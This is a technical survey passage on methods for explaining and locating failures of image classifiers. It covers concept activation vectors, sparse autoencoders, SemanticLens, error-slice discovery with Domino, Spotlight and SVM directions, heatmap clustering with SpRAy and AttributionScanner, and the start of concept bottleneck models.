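TCAV describes a whole class, and the network may classify most of that class correctly. To study errors, an analyst can average over only the misclassified images and use the score of the wrong class, for example the "artifact" score for the women in hats. Kim and colleagues came close to this with a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild cases (level 1) as level 2. TCAV gave a fairly high score at level 1 to a type of aneurysm that is more typical of level 2, and the doctor they consulted wanted the network to give this aneurysm less weight.

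Kim and colleagues also used the captioned photographs to test TCAV itself, since each network's accuracy without captions showed roughly what it relied on. The TCAV scores closely matched this accuracy. They then showed 50 people heatmaps from the same networks and asked how important the picture and the caption were. People answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

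### Finding concepts automatically

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thought of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, removed this requirement with a method called ACE, which extracts candidate concepts from the images of one class:

1. Cut each image into segments at three resolutions, about 15, 50 and 80 per image, to capture textures, parts and whole objects.
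2. Resize each segment, run it through the network and record its activations at a late layer.
3. Cluster the segments by their activations and discard the outliers. Each cluster is a candidate concept.
4. Compute a TCAV score for each cluster.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, using 50 images per class. They then asked thirty people to spot the odd one out among six image segments. The participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. Naming the concepts was harder. On average, 56% of participants chose the most common word or a synonym.

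The importance scores were tested by adding and removing concepts in 1,000 validation images. Adding just the top five concepts recovered roughly 80% of the original accuracy, and removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. In another test, segments from a class's top four concepts were placed at random on a blank background. For 20 of the classes, the network still correctly classified more than 80% of these collages.

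The top concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images that the researchers inspected contained a jersey. The network might well do worse on images of a basketball without a player, although the researchers didn't test that.

ACE is less suited to finding rare causes of failure because it discards segments that appear too seldom to form a cluster, such as grass that shows up in only one picture of a police van. If the network misclassifies vans on grass, ACE will drop the grass concept unless the analyst runs it on the failing images alone.

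### Two interactive systems

A cluster of similar activations may not match anything a person would name. In *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021) let the analyst define the concepts instead. Their system, ConceptExtract, cuts images into patches and displays similar patches close together. The analyst can colour the patches by the network's accuracy, look for what the low-accuracy ones share, and mark a few patches that show the concept and a few that don't.

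ConceptExtract then trains a small detector on the activations of the network being tested, which takes about 50 seconds. The detector gives every patch a confidence between 0 and 1. The analyst corrects some of its mistakes, especially confident ones, and trains it again. This is a form of *active learning*, in which a person labels only the examples likely to help most. After a few rounds, the system shows a TCAV score for the concept and a table of the network's right and wrong answers on the images behind the 50 most confident patches, so the analyst sees evidence that the concept is present together with evidence that the network uses it.

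Zhao and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that detects lost cargo on roads. The network had missed some objects under tree shadows. Using a "shadow" detector, they found that the network did worse on images with shadows, and the TCAV scores indicated that shadow influenced all three of its output classes. They then painted artificial shadows over cargo in the training images and retrained the network. The overlap between predicted and true cargo regions, as a share of their combined area, rose from 50.6% to 53.1%. For a second network, it rose from 57.4% to 58.6%. These gains only weakly support the hypothesis that shadows caused the errors, because the researchers didn't test another alteration for comparison, such as darkening the whole image.

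Concept detectors trained on patches chosen by a person were more precise than those trained on the patches the detector was least sure about, which is how active learning usually chooses examples. For "standard objects", 80% of the top 100 patches were correct after labeling about 3% of the data. Toy cars were harder to detect, and even the precision of a detector trained on all the data fell below 50% beyond the top 50 patches.

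The cargo network's activations were the main obstacle. Replacing them with activations from VGG-16, a general image classifier, raised precision in the top 50 from about 0.4 to 0.7 for toy cars and from 0.5 to 0.9 for dogs. The cargo network had only learned to separate cargo, road and background, a task for which representing dogs is of little use. An analyst can use VGG-16's activations to collect pictures of dogs, but the concept vector must still come from the network under test. The evidence from users is limited to one engineer with over 15 years' experience, who watched a walk-through by video and thought the system was promising for collecting difficult cases.

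ConceptExplainer, by Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), is for people without experience in deep learning. Running ACE and TCAV in advance produced 1,211 concepts for 143 ImageNet classes, and the tool groups similar concepts from different classes. At the global level, a hexagonal map shows all the concepts. At the class level, the user sees the class's concepts ranked by influence, with lines to similar concepts in other classes. At the image level, a grid shows how each concept influenced each prediction, including the wrong ones.

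Ten people, nine of them computer science graduate students, used the system for 86 minutes on average. They explained single classes, compared pairs of classes that GoogLeNet confuses, looked for what seven types of vehicle had in common, and then explored freely. Most found it easy to understand, learn and use. At least two noticed that images labelled "tiger cat" showed real tigers, so some of the network's apparent errors were mistakes in the labels.

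The study had no comparison group and didn't score how often participants' conclusions about the network were correct. It did find that some automatically extracted concepts made no sense to participants and left them stuck. The interface also couldn't answer one participant who asked why images could have strong positive influences and still be misclassified, or another who asked why the letters "police" counted against "police van".

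### Concepts from sparse autoencoders

More recent work looks for concepts in the activations themselves. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used the form

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

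x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec,

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction x̂, and the second keeps most features at zero. Nobody has to supply concept labels. A person names a feature afterwards by looking at the image patches that activate it most.

The analyst can also use the autoencoder to intervene. The analyst computes the features f, records the reconstruction error e = x − x̂, changes a feature, reconstructs the activations, adds e back, and runs the rest of the network on the result. If f′ is the changed set of features, the activations move by exactly W_dec(f′ − f). Like TCAV, this moves the activations in a chosen direction, but the step is large enough to change the prediction.

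Stevens and colleagues tried this on CLIP's image encoder with a dictionary of 24,576 features. When they turned down a feature that responded to blue feathers, the prediction for a photograph of a blue jay changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In a segmentation network built on DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, turning down a "sand" feature changed the predicted labels of sandy regions to "earth" or "water" and left the other labels almost unchanged. These are selected examples, and Stevens and colleagues report few figures on how often such interventions succeed.

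Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured this more systematically in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. Only 10–15% of neurons and autoencoder features affected the output precisely enough to count as steerable, but the autoencoders have far more features than the network has neurons, so they supplied thousands more steerable ones. Suppressing selected features improved results on CelebA, on bird images with misleading backgrounds, and on images with misleading text written on them.

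Features can also describe false alarms, where a list of pedestrian properties helps little. *BlueGlass* (2025) reports a feature that responds to hands in the object detector Grounding DINO, and links it to detections of knives and phones in pictures where the object was absent or unclear. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search for such features by looking for concepts that a network relies on for a class but that rarely occur with that class in unbiased data. Its examples are freight cars and hummingbirds.

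A feature that helps reconstruct the activations may not matter for the prediction. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) strengthened the active features of images in CLIP and improved accuracy by up to 4.12% across nine datasets. To test the best achievable result, they strengthened only selected features, and the gain reached 21.44%. Many of the active features were evidently little use for the task.

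Another objection is that the dictionary depends on the random starting point of training. Paulo and Belrose, as cited in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points learn substantially different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reply that the features that reappear carry most of the information relevant to predictions, while the others have little effect individually and together span similar subspaces in each run. For DINOv2, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) found that the share of matched features with the same effect on the output rises from layer 6 to layer 11. An analyst who attributes an error to one feature should therefore train a second autoencoder from a different starting point and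 check whether the feature reappears.

### SemanticLens

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that makes a network's neurons searchable by text. For each neuron, the tool collects the images that activate it most (30 are enough on ImageNet), crops them to the relevant part, and averages their CLIP embeddings. This average places the neuron in CLIP's embedding space, where an analyst can search for "palm tree" or "watermark". A separate relevance score estimates how much the neuron contributed to a given prediction, so the tool distinguishes concepts the network encodes from those it uses. Neurons that match no listed concept stand out as unexplained, and a person can inspect them.

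In a ResNet50, the neurons relevant to the class "ox" included some for palm trees, carts and Indian people. Dreyer and colleagues then generated pictures that had these concepts but no ox. When the pictures had only one of the concepts, the network's ox score separated them from pictures of real oxen almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98. With all three together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the top five predictions for more than half of the generated pictures. So a network can use an irrelevant concept and still make few errors until several such concepts appear together. Dreyer and colleagues also found relevant neurons for spurious or background concepts in all 26 other ImageNet classes they examined, such as snow for "shovel", though this alone is little evidence of how many errors result.

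Dreyer and colleagues' medical test shows that the list of responsible neurons can be incomplete. A network for detecting melanoma relied on red skin and plasters as evidence against cancer, and somewhat on rulers as evidence for it. They removed the 40 of the layer's 512 neurons that they had linked to such artefacts, but the network remained highly sensitive to the artefacts. Adding a red tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%, presumably because other neurons also carried the information. Only retraining on altered images made a large difference.

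SemanticLens works best when each neuron has a clear meaning. In studies with more than 218 participants, the tool's measures of clarity and similarity had correlations above 0.74 with human judgements. Neurons in vision transformers tended to be less clear than those in ResNets. The tool's descriptions also depend on CLIP, which may group images differently from the network under test.

### How reliable the scores are

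TCAV's most serious problem is that concepts occur together. In the two-unit example, suppose the first unit tracks stripes, the second tracks grass, and the striped photographs contain more grass than the random ones. A network whose zebra score is a₂ ignores stripes. Its gradient is (0, 1), so S is 0.6 for every photograph and "striped" still gets a TCAV score of 1.0. The significance test doesn't detect this, because new random photographs would give much the same vector. The same thing may have happened with the coloured bars of Goyal and colleagues, where colour scored 1.0 but had no effect.

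In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call this entanglement and recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts to see whether they overlap more than they should. If the comparison photographs contain as much grass as the striped ones, the classifier has to rely on the stripes. In a melanoma task, Nicolson and colleagues found that entanglement made the explanations uninterpretable and that changing the comparison images could substantially change what a vector meant. Kim and colleagues' remedy is to train the classifier on one concept against related ones, such as stripes against dots and mesh, which helps to separate textures from each other but doesn't separate stripes from grass.

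The result also depends on the layer. Nicolson and colleagues call two concept vectors consistent if adding the first in an earlier layer always has the same effect as adding the second in a later one. Even a simple step between the layers, such as setting negative numbers to zero, can make this impossible. Adding 1 to a unit at 2 then raises the output by 1, while adding 1 to a unit at −3 changes nothing, so no single vector in the later layer matches both. Nicolson and colleagues advise testing several layers. They also show that a vector can encode position, such as stripes on the left of the image, which matters when failures occur at the edge of the frame. An analyst can use this by training one vector per position and comparing the scores.

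The choice of example images can matter even more. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, computed vectors for 32 concepts in one scene classifier, once with images from the ADE20k dataset and once with images from Pascal. Both sets of vectors detected their concepts well, but the average cosine similarity between a concept's two vectors was only about 0.08, close to a right angle. Two such vectors can easily give derivatives with opposite signs. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using example images that resemble the network's training data. It would also be sensible to repeat the analysis with a second set of images and disregard concepts whose scores change much.

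Ramaswamy and colleagues also object to explanations that use concepts harder to learn than the class being explained. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, but each of these was harder to recognise than a bathroom for a simple classifier using the features of a standard network. It therefore seems doubtful that the network recognises bathrooms by first recognising bathtubs. They conclude that explanations should use only easily learned concepts. This may be too strict, because several weak cues can together give an accurate prediction. For example, a majority vote of five independent cues, each right 80% of the time, is right 94% of the time. Still, a concept that the network barely represents is a poor candidate for the cause of an error.

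Long explanations are also hard to use. In a study with 125 people, participants recognised 72% of the concepts in an image when the explanation had 8 concepts and 57% when it had 32. Participants given 8 concepts predicted the network's output correctly 65% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw example images instead. This difference is small given how much individuals varied.

Stevens and colleagues object that TCAV shows only correlation. This is true of the link between the vector and the concept, because the vector comes from a classifier trained on example photographs. But the link from the vector to the prediction is causal, at least for tiny steps, because the derivative describes how the score would change if the activations moved along the vector. Moving along the vector may also produce activations that no real photograph would.

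Sparse autoencoders allow larger steps, but a person still has to name their features by interpreting some pictures. For example, Stevens and colleagues found a feature in DINOv2 that responded to pictures of Brazil, and they might have named it "Brazil", but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most were of lamps.

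## Clustering errors by image features and attribution maps

To find weaknesses outside their list of concepts, analysts can group a network's errors without concept labels. They run a clustering algorithm on numbers that a network computes from each image, look for clusters with many errors, and work out what the images in a cluster have in common.

The clusters depend mostly on how each image is represented. CLIP's embeddings group images that people would caption in similar words. Embeddings from the network being tested group images that the network treats alike, which may include ducks and geese if it confuses them. Attributions group images whose predictions relied on similar evidence. In the duck example, CLIP might group the failures by the park and the people in it, while attributions would be more likely to group them by the grass.

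### Domino

Ordinary clustering ignores errors, so its clusters may be unrelated to them. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Domino* that appending each image's loss to its embedding as an extra number often fails, probably because the other numbers outweigh the loss.

Their method, Domino, fits a *mixture model*, which treats the images as if they came from several overlapping groups. Each group has its own distribution of embeddings z, true labels y and predicted labels ŷ, and the model assumes that the three are independent within a group. Domino chooses the groups that maximise

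Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ|Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ|Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ|Sⱼ)^γ,

where i runs over the images and j over the groups.

- P(Sⱼ) is the share of all images that belong to group j.
- P(zᵢ|Sⱼ) is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) density around the group's centre, with a separate width for each dimension. It is high for images close to the centre, which keeps the group coherent.
- P(yᵢ|Sⱼ) is the share of the group with the same true label as image i.
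- P(ŷᵢ|Sⱼ) is the share with the same predicted label. Together, the two label terms favour groups with a single type of error, such as X-rays that show a pneumothorax the network missed.

The exponent γ sets how much the labels count compared with the embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues use γ = 10. It has to be this large because the density is a product of 128 factors, one for each dimension that Domino keeps when it compresses a long embedding. Suppose the network misses a person, and "not a person" makes up 60% of the predictions in one group and 2% in another. The first group is then 30 times as likely to produce this prediction. If γ were 1, the image would still go to the second group if that group fit it just 3% better in each dimension, since 1.03¹²⁸ is about 44. With γ = 10, the first group's advantage grows to 30¹⁰, and the second would have to fit about 30% better in each dimension.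 A large γ therefore groups errors together at the expense of coherence, and Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering it when the slices look incoherent.

Domino fits the model by alternately estimating how likely each image is to belong to each group and recalculating the groups from these estimates. Each group starts with images mostly from one cell of the *confusion matrix*, the table of true against predicted labels. Domino fits 25 groups and returns those in which the distributions of true and predicted labels differ most. If every image in a group shows a person but the network finds one in only 40% of them, the difference is |0.4 − 1| + |0.6 − 0| = 1.2.

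This measure can miss errors that cancel each other out. If half of a group are ducks that the network classifies as geese, and the other half are geese that it classifies as ducks, the two distributions are identical and the difference is zero, although every prediction is wrong. Starting from the confusion matrix makes such groups less likely.

To describe a slice, Domino averages the slice's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. It then picks the phrase whose CLIP embedding has the largest dot product with the result. The subtraction removes what the whole class has in common, so that the description of a slice of missed people isn't just "a person". For CelebA, a language model generated the 10,000 candidate phrases by filling in about thirty templates, such as "a photo of a person" followed by blanks.

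### How often Domino finds a known slice

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases, each with one known slice where the network did badly. Of these, 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used brain-wave recordings. They created the slices by making a subclass rare in the training data, by correlating the class with another attribute, or by mislabelling part of a subclass.

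Their measure is *precision-at-10*, the share of the ten highest-ranked images in a discovered slice that belong to the known slice. If the known slice is "pneumothorax without a chest drain" and eight of the top ten X-rays fit that description, the precision is 0.8. When a method returns several slices, its score is the highest precision among them.

Domino identified 36% of the known slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On rare and mislabelled slices in photographs, its mean precision was 0.639, about twice that of the next-best method. In photographs, it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% of cases with rare slices, 41% with correlations and 39% with wrong labels.

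For trained networks on photographs, CLIP embeddings did no better than those from BiT, a network trained on images alone, but both beat the tested network's own embeddings by nearly 15 points. The gap was much smaller for slices created by a correlation, which makes sense because a network that relies on an attribute has to represent it.

For these correlation slices in photographs, sorting the images by confusion-matrix cell worked better than Domino. If a network relies on chest drains to detect a pneumothorax, most of the cases it misses have no drain, so the list of missed cases closely matches the slice. An analyst should try this sorting first because it takes almost no effort.

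Precision-at-10 is lenient because a cluster of 5,000 images can score 1.0 even if the other 4,990 have nothing in common. Picking the best of several slices also requires the answer, which an analyst doesn't have. But the benchmark can also be too strict, because a trained network may have real weaknesses besides the known one, and a method gets no credit for finding them.

### Spotlight and failure directions

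Domino divides up the whole dataset. Spotlight, which d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, introduced a year earlier, looks only for a region with a high loss. It works in the last hidden layer of the network under test and gives each image a weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0),

where xᵢ is the image's embedding, μ is the centre of the spotlight, and a larger τ makes it narrower. Spotlight chooses μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, while keeping the total weight Σ kᵢ above a minimum size. Without the minimum, the best spotlight would shrink to the single worst image. To find another region, the method reduces the losses of the images it has already covered and runs again.

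A spotlight's usefulness depends largely on its minimum size. d'Eon and colleagues tried minimum sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data and settled on 2% for images, because the smallest spotlights showed no common theme and the largest were too broad.

They tested this on a network that predicts gender from the faces in FairFace, a dataset labeled by age, race and gender. One spotlight contained faces in profile, another mostly young children, and a third shadowed or partly hidden faces. A fourth contained Black faces in poor light, and a fifth contained Asian faces. FairFace has no labels for profile views or shadows, so a search over its labels would have missed both. In contrast, the images with the highest losses were an unstructured mixture. Results on chest X-rays were more ambiguous.

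Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, object to using the network's own embeddings because a network can, for example, memorise the few older women in its training data and then represent them very differently from the older women in the test set. The paper uses CLIP's embeddings instead. For each class, it trains a linear classifier called a support vector machine (SVM) to separate the images the network got right from those it got wrong. The *failure direction* is perpendicular to the SVM's boundary, like a concept activation vector, and the images farthest along it should be the hardest for the network.

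The method can also caption the direction using CLIP. It subtracts the embedding of a general phrase, such as "a photo of a person", from that of a more specific one, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache", and checks how closely the difference points along the failure direction. The SVM's accuracy on held-out data indicates how consistent the failure is, because if the errors are scattered at random, no boundary will separate them from correct predictions on new images.

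Jain and colleagues trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on photographs in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images the SVM flagged as likely errors. In another test, they removed many training images of one subclass from each of 20 classes, such as beavers from aquatic mammals. The caption for the underrepresented subclass ranked first in 80% of the classes.

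However, allowing only one direction per class is a severe restriction. If a network misses both people in hats and people in profile, a single direction has to be a compromise between the two groups, and its caption may describe only one group or neither.

### A test against true labels

Gannamaneni and colleagues ran all three methods on the vision transformer that often fails to recognise people in hats. They compared each method's top slice with the five worst slices according to CelebA's own labels, from women in hats to hat wearers who are not bald. The *Jaccard index*, J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, measures the overlap between two slices A and B. It is 1 for identical slices and 0 for slices with no images in common.

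| Method | Images in top slice | Error rate | Overlap with the five worst true slices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domino | 11,726 | 0.62 | 0.13–0.24 |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 0.92 | 0.31–0.32 |
| SVM | 2,642 | 0.43 | 0.11–0.16 |

All three slices have error rates far above the average of 0.056, but Domino's contains 64% of the photographs that the network missed. A single concept is unlikely to explain so many errors, so this slice is little more useful than one group containing all of them. Domino's descriptions of it include "a photo of the vocalist person" and "a photo of a person or author". An engineer can't tell from these which photographs to collect, or whether a new photograph belongs to the slice. Another of Domino's top five slices has an error rate of 0.050, slightly better than average. This can happen because Domino uses predicted probabilities rather than counts of missed images.

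The low overlaps make the methods look worse than they are, because the Jaccard index is also lower when the two sets differ in size. Even if Domino's slice had included all 2,947 women in hats, the index would have been only 0.25. The number of images shared by sets A and B is J(|A| + |B|)/(1 + J), where J is the index. For Spotlight and the 9,795 hat wearers who are not bald, J is 0.31, which gives about 3,280 images, or 81% of Spotlight's slice. So Spotlight had mostly found people in hats. The same calculation gives a little over a third for Domino.

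But Spotlight doesn't provide descriptions, and Gannamaneni and colleagues found it hard to tell from sample photographs what distinguished any of the three slices. The SVM's caption was "a photo of a person wearing a hat", which is correct but leaves out that the network does worst on women.

However, these methods can find weaknesses outside a fixed vocabulary, as Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge. For example, Domino's fifth slice consisted of people playing sports, described as "a photo of a tennis person", and its error rate of 0.18 was about three times the average. No combination of the nine concepts in Gannamaneni and colleagues' own search could have described it. The word "vocalist" may also be a clue that microphones and other held objects cause some of the errors. An analyst could test this by labelling a few hundred photographs for such objects.

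### Clustering heatmaps

Two images can have similar CLIP embeddings even though the network classified them for different reasons. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) looked for such differences with *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which clusters heatmaps instead of images. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its trainer.

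It gets its heatmaps from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which starts with the network's output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. Each unit passes its relevance back in proportion to what it received:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1 from two units, they get 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

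SpRAy shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, calculates how similar they are, and applies spectral clustering. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a common version that keeps only the similarities between near neighbours, stored in a matrix S. The row totals of S form the diagonal of a matrix D. The smallest eigenvalues of the *graph Laplacian*, L = I − D⁻¹S, show how many well-separated groups there are.

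Suppose four heatmaps form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.05 between heatmaps from different pairs. Each row of the similarity matrix sums to 1, excluding each heatmap's similarity to itself, and the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.2, 1.9 and 1.9. The large jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two clusters. If all the similarities were equal, the eigenvalues would be 0 followed by three equal values, which indicates a single cluster.

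Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. For "horse", they found four clusters of heatmaps. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, in another on hurdles and similar surroundings, and in the other two on a source tag, a line of text in the corner that credits the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures have this tag. When they cut out the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the prediction changed to "horse".

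This classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older type that is not a neural network. A deep network trained for the same task did not rely on the tag. But SpRAy showed that the deep network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that software had added to make the pictures square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected heatmaps by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

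SpRAy can therefore find a fault before it causes any errors in the test set. The classifier was right about the tagged horses, so a method that looks for clusters of errors would probably not have returned them. But a SpRAy cluster is not necessarily an error slice, and the analyst still has to work out when the classifier's strategy will fail, in this case on horses without a tag and on other objects with one.

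The tag formed two clusters because it appears in a different place in portrait and landscape pictures. Comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel groups them by position, so errors with the same cause can end up in several clusters. This method also can't easily separate concepts that cover the same area, such as the texture of a background and its colour. Delzer and Bender suggest using attributions from a deeper layer, where the network is more likely to represent such concepts separately.

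They also found that SpRAy struggles with complex features and with very rare groups. Their training sets had 800 images, and the smallest groups in most of them had 8. The clustering makes such groups hard to find. If SpRAy links each heatmap to its ten nearest neighbours, a heatmap in a group of eight can link to only seven others in the group, so at least three of its links must lead outside it.

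### AttributionScanner

A heatmap shows where the evidence was but not what the network detected there. *AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) presents an interactive system that combines both kinds of information. It makes heatmaps with *Grad-CAM* from the last convolutional layer of a network. This layer divides the image into a grid and computes a list of features Fᵢⱼ at each position. Grad-CAM calculates how much the class score would change with each feature, averages this over the grid to get one weight per feature, and adds up the weighted features at each position. It sets negative totals to zero.

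AttributionScanner scales the resulting weights Wᵢⱼ so that they add up to 1 and represents the image by

F_W = Σ Fᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ, summed over all positions in the grid.

Features in the bright parts of the heatmap therefore count for more. For example, two photographs could be represented on a 2-by-2 grid, with one feature for "bird" and one for "water". Both features have the same positive weight for the class "waterbird".

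| Position | Photograph A: (bird, water) | W | Photograph B: (bird, water) | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top left | (6, 0) | 1/2 | (0, 6) | 1/2 |
| Top right | (0, 2) | 1/6 | (2, 0) | 1/6 |
| Bottom left | (0, 2) | 1/6 | (2, 0) | 1/6 |
| Bottom right | (0, 2) | 1/6 | (2, 0) | 1/6 |

An ordinary embedding averages the features over the grid, so both photographs would have the features (1.5, 1.5) and land on the same point. But the heatmap is brightest on the bird in A and on the water in B. For A, F_W is ½(6, 0) + 3 × ⅙(0, 2) = (3, 1), and for B it is (1, 3). These vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so the photographs land well apart.

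The distance between A and B reflects only where the evidence is concentrated, because over the whole grid the bird and the water contribute equally to the score in both photographs. An analyst still needs to look at the images and heatmaps to judge whether the network relied on the background.

To find slices, AttributionScanner projects the F_W vectors onto a plane and runs K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of K centres and moves the centres until they settle. It increases K until the slices are coherent, which by default means that a slice's F_W vectors have an average cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their mean. This threshold is not very strict. A slice with just photographs A and B would pass, because their mean vector is (2, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each of them.

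The slices appear as tiles in a *mosaic*. Each tile has the outline of its slice on the plane and contains an artificial image, which the system generates so that its features match the slice's average F_W. The border's colour can show accuracy. An analyst can click a tile to see the real photographs and their heatmaps. Eight of the ten machine-learning experts who tried the system strongly agreed that these views together gave them a full understanding of a slice, but two were neutral or somewhat disagreed that the artificial images were enough by themselves.

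In one case study, the experts examined a network that detects gray hair in CelebA with 98% accuracy. The tiles for some slices showed gray hair, as they should. Other slices had high accuracy although the network relied on the mouth or the eyes. The tile for a slice with 72% accuracy showed only colourful patterns, and the heatmaps showed that the network was using the background. In another slice, photographs counted as missed gray hair had been mislabelled.

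A second study used Waterbirds, a dataset where 95% of the training images show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land. In one slice, very different birds appeared against similar land backgrounds, and the network mistook many waterbirds for landbirds. In another slice, where the birds looked much alike, the network relied on the birds. The background therefore seems to matter most when the birds vary.

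An analyst who marks one slice as "spurious" or "core" also gets an estimate for the others. AttributionScanner uses an algorithm called *label spreading*, which repeats the step

Y(t+1) = α T Y(t) + (1 − α) Y(0).

Y(0) contains the analyst's marks, T contains the similarities between images, with each row scaled to add up to 1, and α is a number between 0 and 1. In each round, an image's value becomes a mixture of its neighbours' values and its own original mark. Each slice ends up with a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to involve a spurious correlation, and the analyst can override this score.

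Spreading marks across slices saves work if slices with the same fault lie close together and far from the sound ones. Xuan and colleagues point out that this can fail when there are many classes. For example, slices of huskies and king penguins may lie far apart even though the network relies on the animal in both. The scores are best used to decide which slices to inspect next, though retraining with the spread marks did reduce reliance on backgrounds.

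### Groups that the settings create or hide

K-means returns as many clusters as the analyst asks for, even if the data have no natural groups. With too few clusters, a weakness that affects only a few pictures can go unnoticed in a large cluster. Suppose a network fails on 24 of 30 pictures of people in profile, but the clustering groups them with 970 other pictures on which it makes 29 errors. The cluster's error rate is 5.3%, which looks unremarkable.

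Too many clusters cause the opposite problem. If a network has an error rate of 5% and its errors are random, a given cluster of 40 images has a 1.4% chance of containing six or more errors, at least three times the average rate. With 50 such clusters, the chance that at least one looks this bad is about 50%. Many clusters can also split one fault into several, as happened with the source tag.

None of the automatic rules for choosing the number of groups removes the problem. AttributionScanner's coherence threshold depends on the features, because vectors without negative numbers tend to have high cosine similarities anyway. SpRAy's jump in the eigenvalues is clear in the four-heatmap example but may be hard to find when the groups lack clear boundaries. It is safer to try several settings and see which groups persist.

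Projection onto a plane adds distortions. The usual methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep each image close to its nearest neighbours. This isn't fully possible, because a plane can hold only three points that are all equally far from each other, while a 128-dimensional space can hold 129. If many images are about equally different, the projection must place some closer together than others, and these can look like a group. It may also separate images that were neighbours. In both methods, the distances between far-apart groups and the apparent size of a group mean little.

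How much this matters depends on when the projection happens. SpRAy finds its clusters first and uses t-SNE only to display them, so a misleading plot doesn't change the clusters. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy by projecting the eigenvectors with t-SNE or UMAP for people to inspect, so the plot has more influence on what they notice. AttributionScanner runs K-means and label spreading on the UMAP coordinates. If UMAP puts two unrelated slices side by side, a "spurious" mark can spread from one to the other.

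UMAP's settings can also change the groups. For example, UMAP tends to break the data into small islands when it considers few neighbours for each image. Xuan and colleagues used 5 neighbours for the hair study and 20 for the bird study.

Projecting first can still be a reasonable choice. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which searches for error groups in two dimensions. Its projection method was chosen because biologists use it to identify cell types, a task that also involves finding small groups of points in a high-dimensional space. To check a group, an analyst can measure its coherence in the original space and repeat the projection with a different random seed and number of neighbours. A group that appears in only one of the maps is probably an artefact of the projection.

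## Clustering errors by mispredicted concepts

CB-SLICE, the method from Konforti and colleagues, takes its descriptions of error groups from the failing network itself rather than from a person or CLIP. This requires the network to be a concept bottleneck model, which must predict a list of named concepts before it can predict a class.

### How a concept bottleneck works

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) builds such a network from two parts. The *concept encoder* g turns an image x into a probability for each concept, ĉ = g(x), and the *label predictor* f turns those probabilities into a class, ŷ = f(ĉ). The predictor never receives the image, so for bird photographs it has to score each of 200 species from 112 probabilities, such as 0.9 for a black wing and 0.2 for a hooked beak.

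There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the encoder learns from images and their true concepts, and the predictor learns from true concepts and their true classes. In sequential training, the predictor learns from the finished encoder's outputs instead, so it can adapt to the encoder's usual mistakes. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

class loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses).

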